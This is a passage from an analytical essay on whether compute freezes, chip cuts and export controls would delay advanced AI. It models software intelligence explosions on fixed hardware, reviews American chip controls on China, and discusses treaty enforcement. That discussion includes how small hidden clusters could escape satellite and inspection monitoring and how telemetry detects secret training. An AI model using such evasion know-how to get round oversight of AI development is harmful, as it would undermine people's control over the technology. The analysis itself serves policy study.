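They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own projection of its spending, in which compute keeps growing, at close to the historical pace until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under this projection, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than under the simple trend. If the flattening is real, the delays get longer, and even week-long tasks at 50 per cent reliability are delayed by seven years instead of two. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows.

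### When compute stops growing altogether

Read literally, the rule says that zero growth in compute means zero growth in time horizon. But it describes where growth rates settle in the long run. For the years after a freeze, we can solve the ideas equation with E held constant:

A(t) = A₀ × (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

Here A₀ is the efficiency of methods at the moment of the freeze, g is its growth rate at that moment, and t is the number of years since. After the freeze, efficiency grows as a power of time instead of exponentially. It never stops growing, but its growth rate, g ÷ (1 + βgt), keeps falling.

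Whitfill and colleagues estimate that methods improve about 3.5-fold a year, which makes g about 1.25, and that γ is 0.454. They do not estimate β separately. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses values from 0.3 to 1 in a similar equation. If training and experiment compute both freeze, those values give the following results:

| β | Gain in methods after ten years | Gain in time horizon after ten years | Time until progress falls to a quarter of its old speed |
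|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 180-fold | 11-fold | 2.4 years |
| 0.5 | 53-fold | 6-fold | 1.5 years |
| 1 | 14-fold | 3-fold | 9 months |
| No freeze, old trends continue | 280,000-fold | 145,000-fold | – |

In this model, growth in the time horizon falls to about half its old rate on the day of the freeze, because training runs stop growing. Growth then gradually slows further as ideas get harder to find. Research eventually reaches Habryka's figure of a quarter of its old speed and keeps slowing.

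Whitfill and colleagues' equation leaves out researchers and treats experiment compute as the only input to research. They acknowledge that this assumption rules out rapid progress on fixed hardware. Their appendix adds researchers, giving labour about two thirds of the weight based on an estimate for OpenAI, where staff numbers have grown 1.6-fold a year. If staff kept growing at that rate while compute stayed frozen, methods would eventually improve by about 1.35-fold a year and the time horizon would double every five years. No company can increase its human staff that fast for long, but it might be able to do so with AI researchers.

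### Freezing in 2027 or in 2029

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2040*, built a more detailed model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) accounts for the automation of research and forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as superintelligence and the automated coder, which takes over all coding. In June 2026, one of the model's developers used it to calculate the effect of stopping all growth in training and experiment compute. The calculation used the parameters of Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked on *AI 2040*.

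| Growth in compute | Automated coder arrives | Further time to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | 2030 | 1.33 years |
| Stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| Stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

The earlier freeze delays the automated coder by nine years, and the later one delays it by about one year. The delays differ because a freeze stops the supply of new chips but leaves existing ones in place, so every laboratory keeps the compute for experiments that it had when the freeze began.

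A freeze leaves a laboratory short of compute only relative to the growth that would otherwise have happened, so the shortage builds up over time. The modellers estimate from interviews and surveys that ten times the experiment compute gives about 2.5 times the research effort. Experiment compute was growing about threefold a year, so after one year of a freeze a laboratory has about a third of the compute it would have had, and its research effort is lower by a factor of about 1.5. If the threefold growth would have continued, the factor after three years is about 3.7.

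In the developer's rough reconstruction, compute supplies about 70 per cent of the growth in research effort and human labour the rest. A freeze therefore gradually slows software growth towards 30 per cent of its normal rate, with an average of about half over the first 12 years. With the lost growth in training runs included, overall progress falls to roughly a quarter of normal speed, the same as Habryka's guess. A freeze in 2029 leaves only about 15 months before the automated coder arrives, too little time for most of this slowdown to take effect. By the time of that freeze, two more years of growth would also have multiplied the stock of experiment compute by four to nine.

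The nine-year delay is probably no longer achievable, because it required a freeze at the start of 2027 and, as of December 2026, no government is about to impose one. The model's baseline may also be too late. Three months after releasing the model, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. If the new forecast is right, a freeze in early 2027 would come only about 18 months before that milestone, and the result would be closer to the one in the 2029 row.

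Compute growth may slow even without a law, in which case a freeze would add less delay. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each further tenfold increase in a laboratory's stock of compute adds about a year to the time needed to build that stock. Laboratories could still enlarge their training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by moving chips from experiments, and they could do the same under a freeze. A company that used 10 per cent of its research compute for final training runs could make the next one up to ten times larger without buying any chips, though it would have to give up its experiments.

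### Automated researchers on fixed hardware

The most serious objection to a freeze is that AI systems could replace the missing hardware with their own labour. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes how. Once AI can do all the work of AI research, a company can run many copies of it on the chips used for training (hundreds of thousands for a frontier model of early 2025). If the copies find more efficient methods, the same chips can run more or better AI researchers, who find further improvements. If this loop keeps accelerating without new hardware, it is called a software intelligence explosion.

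Whether software progress accelerates depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. In Forethought's toy example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. The three doublings then take two months, three months and four and a half months, and progress fizzles out. If the second doubling takes only three papers, it takes a month and a half, and each later doubling takes less time than the one before.

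Forethought sums this up in one number, r, which is how many times software doubles each time total research doubles. Each software doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if r is above 1. Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, and at 0.8 for computer chess. The corresponding ratio in Whitfill and colleagues' work, λ/β, is about 0.95 for OpenAI. These estimates fall on both sides of 1, and none is precise enough to show whether progress would accelerate.

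Software could improve quickly even in a fizzle. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also treats as unknown how much research speeds up when AI first takes it over and how far software can improve before it reaches fundamental limits.

Forethought concludes that if a software explosion is possible, AI could become extremely powerful without any increase in hardware, and FLOP thresholds would quickly become outdated. A hardware freeze would help only if it came early enough to delay the automation of research, or if the automated researchers ran short of compute for experiments.

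### How far labour can replace experiments

Economists describe such shortages with a production function that limits how well one input can replace another. Applied to AI research, it is:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y here is the speed of software progress, K is compute, L is the labour of human and AI researchers, and α is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ determines how easily labour can stand in for compute. If ρ is zero, more labour always helps, with no upper limit. If ρ is negative, progress on fixed compute has a maximum speed that no number of researchers can exceed. With equal weights, that maximum is 2^(−1/ρ) times the present speed:

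| ρ | Maximum speed on fixed compute |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.15 | about 100 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | No maximum |

Epoch AI used a ρ of −0.4, based on a study of American manufacturing, to argue that a software explosion would soon run out of compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that manufacturing data are a poor guide. In manufacturing studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. These studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Over longer periods, firms reorganise around whatever they have plenty of, and estimates of ρ move closer to zero. Forethought thinks the true value is most likely between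 −0.2 and 0, which would leave the early part of an explosion almost unaffected.

Those are good reasons to distrust −0.4, but they don't establish a better number. Forethought also argues that researchers need experiments rather than compute as such, and that more efficient methods let them run more experiments on the same chips. One objection is that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count. Forethought replies that such experiments became rarer over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips, and progress did not slow. But researchers' total compute grew every year of that decade, so this is weak evidence about what happens when the total stops growing.

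Direct evidence on ρ is scarce. According to METR, the AI Futures Model uses a median of −0.15 for labour and compute, and its makers consider zero plausible. They estimate that unlimited coding labour alone would increase research effort by at most about 15-fold. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate ρ from AI companies' spending was inconclusive. They propose an experiment in which companies randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and compute, though this would be expensive.

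Forethought put the chance of a software explosion at 10 to 40 per cent, defining it as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on the same hardware. A government that relies on a hardware freeze accepts a risk of about that size, unless it also restricts the use of AI in research.

### Whether AI research can already sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI has reached the point where its progress would speed up even if human labour and compute stayed constant. Below that point, a freeze makes progress fade. Above it, progress accelerates despite the freeze. Their condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

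- the return to research, meaning the growth rate of methods divided by the growth rate of research effort, which they set at 1 because both roughly triple each year;
- the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the number of index points gained when methods become 2.7 times as efficient, about 6.5.

The gain in research effort per point therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the current value from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models rose by 16 points over the period in which this gain appeared. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so the gain is 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure too high, which would make the true value even lower.

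This reassurance is fragile because both the estimate and the threshold are uncertain. The 9 per cent is an average since February 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the value to be rising. If the whole gain had come with the last eight points, the value would be 19 per cent per point. The threshold falls to 7 per cent, already below the estimate, with Epoch AI's tenfold rate for methods and the same growth in research effort. It rises to about 42 per cent with the 1.5-fold a year that Gundlach and colleagues found for small training runs. That slower rate may be the relevant one under a hardware limit, although researchers who expected the limit to last would have more reason to look for methods that suit small runs.

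There is also direct evidence about how AI agents do research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, presumably because it judged the work worth the compute. But when METR had agents speed up the training of nanoGPT, the agents found the easy improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements for longer.

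METR's own growth model forecasts that AI will do 99 per cent of AI research and development by about 2032, assuming that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. The note does not cover a freeze, but its equation for software efficiency, S, implies what one would do:

dS/dt = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

L is human labour, C is compute, α and ζ are their weights, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. As f approaches 1, people concentrate on the few remaining tasks, so the term in brackets grows, but in METR's formula it grows no faster than S^v, where v measures how quickly better AI turns into more automation. With labour and compute frozen, dS/dt therefore rises no faster than S^(1 − β + αv). METR's ranges put αv at 0.23 or less and β at 0.3 or more, so the exponent is always below 1 and growth slows down. In this model, rapid progress needs a growing supply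 of chips. But METR deliberately assumes that AI never automates the last human tasks, so the result doesn't rule out an explosion after full automation.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold by comparing how much each gain in capability helps produce the next with how fast progress gets harder. In his model, adding compute speeds up research but does not necessarily move it across the threshold. A compute shortage can delay the use of a more capable system while the research behind it continues.

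In one of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, superintelligence needs 100 times the compute of AGI, and the available compute grows by 28 per cent a year. If developers have eight times the compute AGI needs when it arrives, hardware doesn't delay superintelligence. If they have only twice as much, superintelligence arrives about 16 years after AGI instead of 12. The software already exists during those extra four years, so anyone who obtained enough chips could run it immediately.

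### Cutting the stock of chips

Governments could also take existing chips out of use. Nearly all published models deal with slower growth or a freeze, but one variant of the AI Futures Model covers a cut. It compares two companies that have just reached the same milestone. One keeps its research compute and labour at their current levels, while the other loses nine tenths of its compute and stays at that lower level. The company with less compute takes about six times as long to reach the next milestone, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. This slowdown comes on top of the effect of a freeze, since the company with more compute is frozen too.

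Ordinary growth models handle a cut badly because they multiply the efficiency of today's methods by all the compute a company has ever spent on training. If the modeller divides that total by ten, the company's best model suddenly gets worse, although nobody has deleted it. If the total stays, every new method also improves training runs that ended years ago, and the cut hardly seems to matter. The variant avoids both errors by treating training as one continuous run in which a new method only improves operations performed after its discovery. The slowdown, N, is then approximately:

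N = (k × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

Here k is the factor by which research effort falls, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If ideas hardly get harder to find, the company loses only research effort, and N is close to k. If they get harder to find very quickly, better methods can't make up for the lost training compute, and N approaches the full factor of ten. With k at 2.5 and β at 1, N is 5.

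A real cut might slow progress more than this, because some advances require training a new model from scratch. Timing matters less for a cut than for a freeze, because a cut reduces experiments and training from the first day. In the simulations, a cut two years before the automated coder still slowed progress about fivefold. But a cut can still come too late. Someone used the same framework to model military strikes on 90 per cent of the leading laboratory's compute, combined with an attack on the chip supply chain. In that model, superintelligence was delayed by about 7.5 years, but by only six months if the strike came shortly before the superintelligence would have finished training.

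Habryka has proposed a policy that relies on this dependence on hardware and is roughly the reverse of Plan A in *AI 2040*. He would let research continue but heavily restrict the supply of chips, which he expects would make better methods come much more slowly. He thinks that in many possible worlds this alone would gain 15 to 30 years.

The freeze calculations support, at best, the lower end of that range. If growth stops at the start of 2027, superintelligence arrives after 2044, at least 13 years late. If it stops in 2029, the delay is about four years. A deep cut could plausibly cause a longer delay. In the 2029 case, four years separate the automated coder from superintelligence, and multiplying that gap by six gives 24 years, though this mixes two calculations with different starting points.

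Since Habryka's plan leaves research open, anyone with hidden chips would benefit from it. A member of the *AI 2040* team raised this problem about a related plan to dismantle the chip industry. A secret project with 100,000 chips could gain a large advantage in a world without legal data centres, though it would gain little in a world full of them. By the ideas equation, ten years of research under a freeze would make methods 14 to 180 times as efficient, so those 100,000 chips could then do the work of at least 1.4 million at the start of the freeze. A cut in hardware would reduce that gain by leaving researchers fewer experiments, but it would also make the hidden chips a larger share of all remaining chips.

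## What American chip controls on China have shown

No government has imposed a worldwide freeze or cut in AI chips, so nobody can check the growth models against one. The closest thing to a test is the American effort, begun in October 2022, to keep advanced chips out of China. For four years it has restricted the hardware available to a large and capable AI industry while that industry's main competitors bought all the chips they could afford.

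### Four years of rules

The first rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office of the US Commerce Department that runs the controls. It restricted chips according to their arithmetic speed and the speed of their links to other chips, which ruled out Nvidia's A100. Nvidia answered with the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic about as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower links. By the time BIS banned these too, Chinese customers had bought about 237,000 of them, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

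The main steps since then were:

- **October 2023:** BIS banned the A800 and H800 and set much stricter limits on arithmetic. Nvidia designed the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the arithmetic speed of its H200 but fast memory, so it is good at running finished models. China bought some 1.5 million.
- **April 2025:** The United States restricted the H20 as well. It relented in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip itself.
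- **January 2026:** BIS set conditions for licensing some advanced chips to China. Under the text in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what customers in the United States receive.
- **19 November 2026:** A new rule extended the controls to rented chips.

Chinese companies had begun renting advanced chips as a substitute for buying them. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand for the chips fell in China and rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where data centres sold computing time to Chinese companies. These rentals seemed to be legal, but BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already forbade them.

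The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November rule requires a licence for chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. The threshold for "significant" is the equivalent of about 750 H100s, at one site or across linked sites. Shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil now need licences too, with an exception for American companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

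The rule is far looser than anything MIRI has proposed. A cluster of 750 H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed could reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 16 days and repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in seven weeks.

### How much hardware got through

ChinaTalk's analyst Aqib Zakaria tried to count every chip that Chinese companies could use, by whatever route they had obtained it:

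| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A colleague who worked backwards from the needs of Chinese models reached nearly the same total. Smuggled and rented chips make up slightly more than half of it. At least some Chinese companies use distant data centres for large training runs, which Zakaria doubted they could do. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) lists Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, among the companies training models in Southeast Asia.

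The estimate of how much compute has been smuggled into China may be too low. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts it at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the compute inside China, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000 of these. The rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling, and Epoch AI considers any detection rate from 10 to 80 per cent plausible.

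Even with these leaks, the controls left China with far less AI hardware than the United States. China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents are about what OpenAI and Anthropic together used at the end of 2025, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China made itself. Domestic production is not closing the gap. Huawei, the largest Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that figure could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips.

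### How far Chinese models trail

In early 2024, more than a dozen industry insiders and engineers said China was at least a year behind in generative AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s rush to dominate AI comes with a twist*. The gap has since narrowed. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones on its capabilities index by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

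A more recent measurement gives a shorter lag. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched the score of each leading open one. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amazon is one of five companies that together own about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, so access to chips is not the only thing that determines the lag.

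Public test scores probably understate how far behind trailing developers are. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on public ones, but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

In April, Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index had declared the gap between the United States and China "effectively closed". Anthropic's top model then led by 2.7 per cent. But percentages depend on the test. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* listed the leading American model at 65 points and the leading Chinese one at 47 in November, on an index with newer and harder components. A lag in months is more useful for judging a hardware limit, because the limit is supposed to cause delay.

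### What the companies have said

DeepSeek has acknowledged that American chip controls significantly impede its progress, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, a 2025 analysis of American AI policy. A few days after Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, it acknowledged on X that the model ran slowly: "We've heard your feedback—Kimi K2 is SLOOOOOOOOOOOOW". According to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*, DeepSeek delayed a launch that summer to avoid similar trouble, and the chip shortage affected running models more than training them.

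Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that Alibaba and Moonshot rely more than other Chinese developers on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of compute because they can reuse the answer to one expensive query many times.

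The most specific forecast concerns Moonshot, which has released a major model every six months: K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 that July. The company expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. A person familiar with its operations said that data centres in China could not make up the shortfall, and that Kimi K4 might slip to the middle of 2027. The forecast can't be used to calibrate the growth models because it is an anonymous account of an internal expectation and omits the share of compute Moonshot would lose.

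### Slowed down, or driven to efficiency

Supporters of the controls conclude from this that scarcity has slowed Chinese developers. A competing view took hold in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model comparable to OpenAI's o1, and charged about 4 per cent of o1's price for access. Swanson and Tobin wrote in *Did US tech control failure spur China's AI leap?* that the restrictions appeared to have pushed Chinese researchers to do more with less. If so, a hardware limit might speed up the search for more efficient methods that defeat it.

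DeepSeek's success is poor evidence for this, because the company was not especially short of good chips when it built the model. It trained V3, the basis of R1, on H800s, which it could buy legally until October 2023, and it had acquired at least 10,000 A100s by 2021, before the controls began. The case is mainly evidence that the rules were slow. Jimmy Goodrich of the Rand Corporation said, "You can't control what's already there." Rhodium Group notes that Huawei also had ample time to stockpile the fast memory that AI chips need, because the press reported the planned restrictions six months before they took effect in December 2024. MIRI's draft would have the same weakness, because one to two years would pass between its writing and its entry into force.

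Black-market prices are better evidence that the shortage is real. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and in one case buyers paid $103 million for about $50 million worth of chips. But these prices don't refute the efficiency reading, because a company with better methods gets more out of every chip and so has more reason to pay for extra ones.

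The size of the lag offers a rough way to separate the two readings. Suppose Chinese developers had methods as good as their American rivals' and differed only in hardware. By Epoch AI's shares, the United States has 7.2 times as much compute as China. Training compute at the frontier grows about fivefold a year, and methods improve threefold by the standard estimate, so effective compute grows 15-fold a year. At that rate, the hardware gap would produce a lag of 8.7 months, or six months if methods improve tenfold a year instead.

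The average lag of seven months lies within that range, so it is no evidence that scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient than everyone else. Raschka's lag of about three months does suggest such an advantage, since it would mean that they get roughly three times as much out of each operation as the Americans. But the calculation wrongly treats national totals as training budgets, and a threefold advantage could come from distillation or tuning for public benchmarks as easily as from better methods. It is also small compared with the hundredfold gains that people on both sides of the argument sometimes have in mind.

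Z.AI, another Chinese developer, shows both effects. In November 2026 it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, and said a new design let it match models three or four times as large. Its next flagship, GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, missed its planned release that month, and a source told Reuters that the new computing restrictions could delay it until 2027. Rhodium Group's view of DeepSeek also applies to Z.AI: efficient methods make large-scale compute more valuable and don't replace it, since companies with more chips adopt the same methods and build bigger models.

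The coming year should provide a cleaner test of the controls, although two causes of delay will overlap, because American companies have tightened their defences against distillation just as the government restricts rented chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two might delay different kinds of release. Blocking distillation should mostly delay intermediate releases, which developers make by further training an existing model, while losing rented chips should mostly delay new flagships, which need a large pre-training run. If companies like Moonshot keep releasing good updates in 2027 but their flagships arrive late, the chip shortage will be the more likely cause.

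### Learning from an unrestricted leader

Even clear evidence of how the controls affected Chinese AI would be hard to apply to a worldwide limit, because Chinese developers have been able to learn from competitors who faced no limit. Some of what they learned was public. In 2023 the Chinese start-up 01.AI topped a ranking of open models with a system that used technology from Meta's LLaMA. OpenAI's o1 later showed that reinforcement learning could produce a model that reasons at length. DeepSeek still had to work out how to do this, but it knew it was possible, and it matched o1 four months later.

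Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, transfers more than ideas. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* reports that Reuters reviewed over 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. In a typical early project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

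By September 2026 Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. The White House alleged that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to create Kimi K3, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*. Moonshot attributes K3's gains to changes in the model's architecture. But a Reuters source said that safeguards against distillation had slowed the company, and that it had turned to models from Google and Meta as those from OpenAI and Anthropic became harder to use.

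China's lag behind the leader is a poor measure of how fast a restricted industry would advance by itself. A developer that stays seven months behind for three years has improved as fast as the leader, but much of that progress may depend on the leader's work. Under a worldwide limit, no unrestricted leader would supply stronger models to learn from or show, as o1 did, that a new approach works at scale. Smugglers would also have fewer chips to draw on. The current supply is very large, and Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips equals only about 3 per cent of the world's stock.

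All of these differences suggest that the Chinese experience understates the effect of a worldwide limit. Another difference suggests the opposite. American companies have had little reason to save compute, and under a worldwide limit their researchers would join the search for methods that need less of it. What Chinese researchers have found in four years is therefore a low estimate of what the whole field might find.

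The controls have also tested only a moderate and leaky shortage. They reduced China to roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute, which is still millions of H100-equivalents. DeepSeek-V3, the standard example of what developers can achieve with scarce compute, took more than three times the 10^24 FLOP that MIRI would allow for a training run. The controls therefore provide no data on an industry held to that limit.

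### Narrow AI under the controls

Until November 2026 the American rules distinguished chips mainly by their specifications and buyers, so a hospital and a chatbot company in China faced the same restrictions on an H100. The new rule makes an exception based on use, for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Regulators evidently think they can tell such narrow AI from the AI they want to restrict, although both run on the same chips.

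There is little evidence of what happened to narrow AI in China under the controls. Surveillance, at least, did not stop for lack of hardware. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that advanced chips power an extensive system for monitoring religious and ethnic minorities and political dissidents. In industry, the documents Reuters reviewed show that Beijing has encouraged distillation as a way to put small, cheap models into factories. But some of these models' skills come from large American models that chip limits have not affected.

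## Whether hardware limits could be enforced

The American controls leaked partly because China had no reason to help enforce them. If both countries signed a treaty, each government would have a reason to police its own companies. Each would still want proof that the other had declared its existing chips, was sending new ones to declared sites, was not training forbidden models there, and was not secretly looking for methods that need fewer chips.

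*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals. It concludes that inspectors could control the chips they know about and track new ones from the factory. Finding hidden chips is harder, and becomes infeasible as violations require less compute. Most proposals concentrate on chips inspectors already know about.

### Finding the chips that already exist

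The search would start with sales records. Epoch AI has used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI has identified the sites of just 15 per cent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites.

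Governments could also use customs files, building permits and informers to find chips. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the AI Futures Project expects the United States and China to be able to locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips under its plan. By ChinaTalk's count, China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents on its own territory, so the unlocated 1.5 per cent would be about 27,000. Running at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, those chips would pass MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about ten hours and match the compute used to train Grok 4 in seven months. The AI Futures Project calculates that a project with the hidden 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Its plan therefore tolerates some forbidden training, as long as the cheater stays far behind the legal projects.

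Satellites can find large sites without anyone's cooperation, mainly by their cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, and the cooling towers it needs are unusually large for a building of only 2,000 square metres. Smaller sites are harder to identify this way because they use the same cooling equipment as ordinary businesses.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | FLOP in 100 days |
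|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | 9 × 10^25 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 9 × 10^24 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 9 × 10^23 |

The first three columns follow Koopmanschap and Barten, and the last uses the same assumptions about speed as above. An image classifier they cite recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that. Electricity records don't help much more, because a steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill, and millions of businesses use as much power as a cluster of 100 chips.

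The figure of 10,000 rests on this one small test, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, the paper says that secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, though the upper end would be difficult.

How hard it is to hide a banned training run depends on the cap. Two proposals from 2025, one by Miotti and colleagues and one by Aguirre, would ban runs above 10^27 FLOP. Finishing a run of that size in 100 days takes about 117,000 H100s, which would be hard to hide. Reaching MIRI's cap in the same time takes 117, which would nearly fit in one container. MIRI admits that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably, but judging by the table, the same seems true of clusters hundreds of times larger. MIRI's draft therefore depends much more on sales records and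 informers than on satellites.

Governments would also hide more chips the longer they saw a treaty coming. In *The Closing Window*, MIRI's Peter Barnett (2026) warns that states might stockpile chips before a ban and refuse to open military data centres. (He is not the Barnett who helped devise the Direct Approach.) He considers widespread chip proliferation close to irreversible.

### Controlling new chips

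New chips are easier to control because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory in quantity, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of sites.

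A secret chip factory is not a realistic way around hardware limits for now. Chipmaking is among the most complex industrial processes, and new manufacturing methods have historically taken decades to mature. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that even if a cheater later needed only simple chips, the factory would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

The concentrated supply chain is mostly under American and allied control, which is a weak point for enforcement. China made about 900,000 of the H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's count, so American inspectors would need access to Chinese factories, and Chinese inspectors would expect the same in return. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how either side would check the other's domestic enforcement. Smuggling would also remain possible, and a lower cap would make it more rewarding because a small stolen shipment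 would be enough to exceed it.

Barnett recommends keeping the supply chain concentrated with export controls on manufacturing equipment. He also suggests limiting chip purchases by small buyers, who could rent computing time instead. That would keep the chips in a few large buildings but give the owners of those buildings more control over everyone else's access to computing power.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

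Current laws with compute thresholds rely on developers to report their own training runs. A treaty between rivals needs independent measurement. Inspections and monitoring with tamper-proof cameras could start soon. Researchers are still developing other tools. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes putting a device on every cable into a data centre, which would record a cryptographic fingerprint of the data passing through. An auditor could later demand the data behind any fingerprint and have a secure facility check it. Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of the declared work to see whether it gives the same results.

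The best recent evidence is for a simpler method, detecting training from a chip's built-in sensors. Training and inference load a chip differently, partly because adjusting a model's parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the model forwards. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine sensors once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They used readings from about 1,400 runs on nine kinds of Nvidia chip to build a program that recognised training with 98.2 per cent accuracy, without access to the models or their data.

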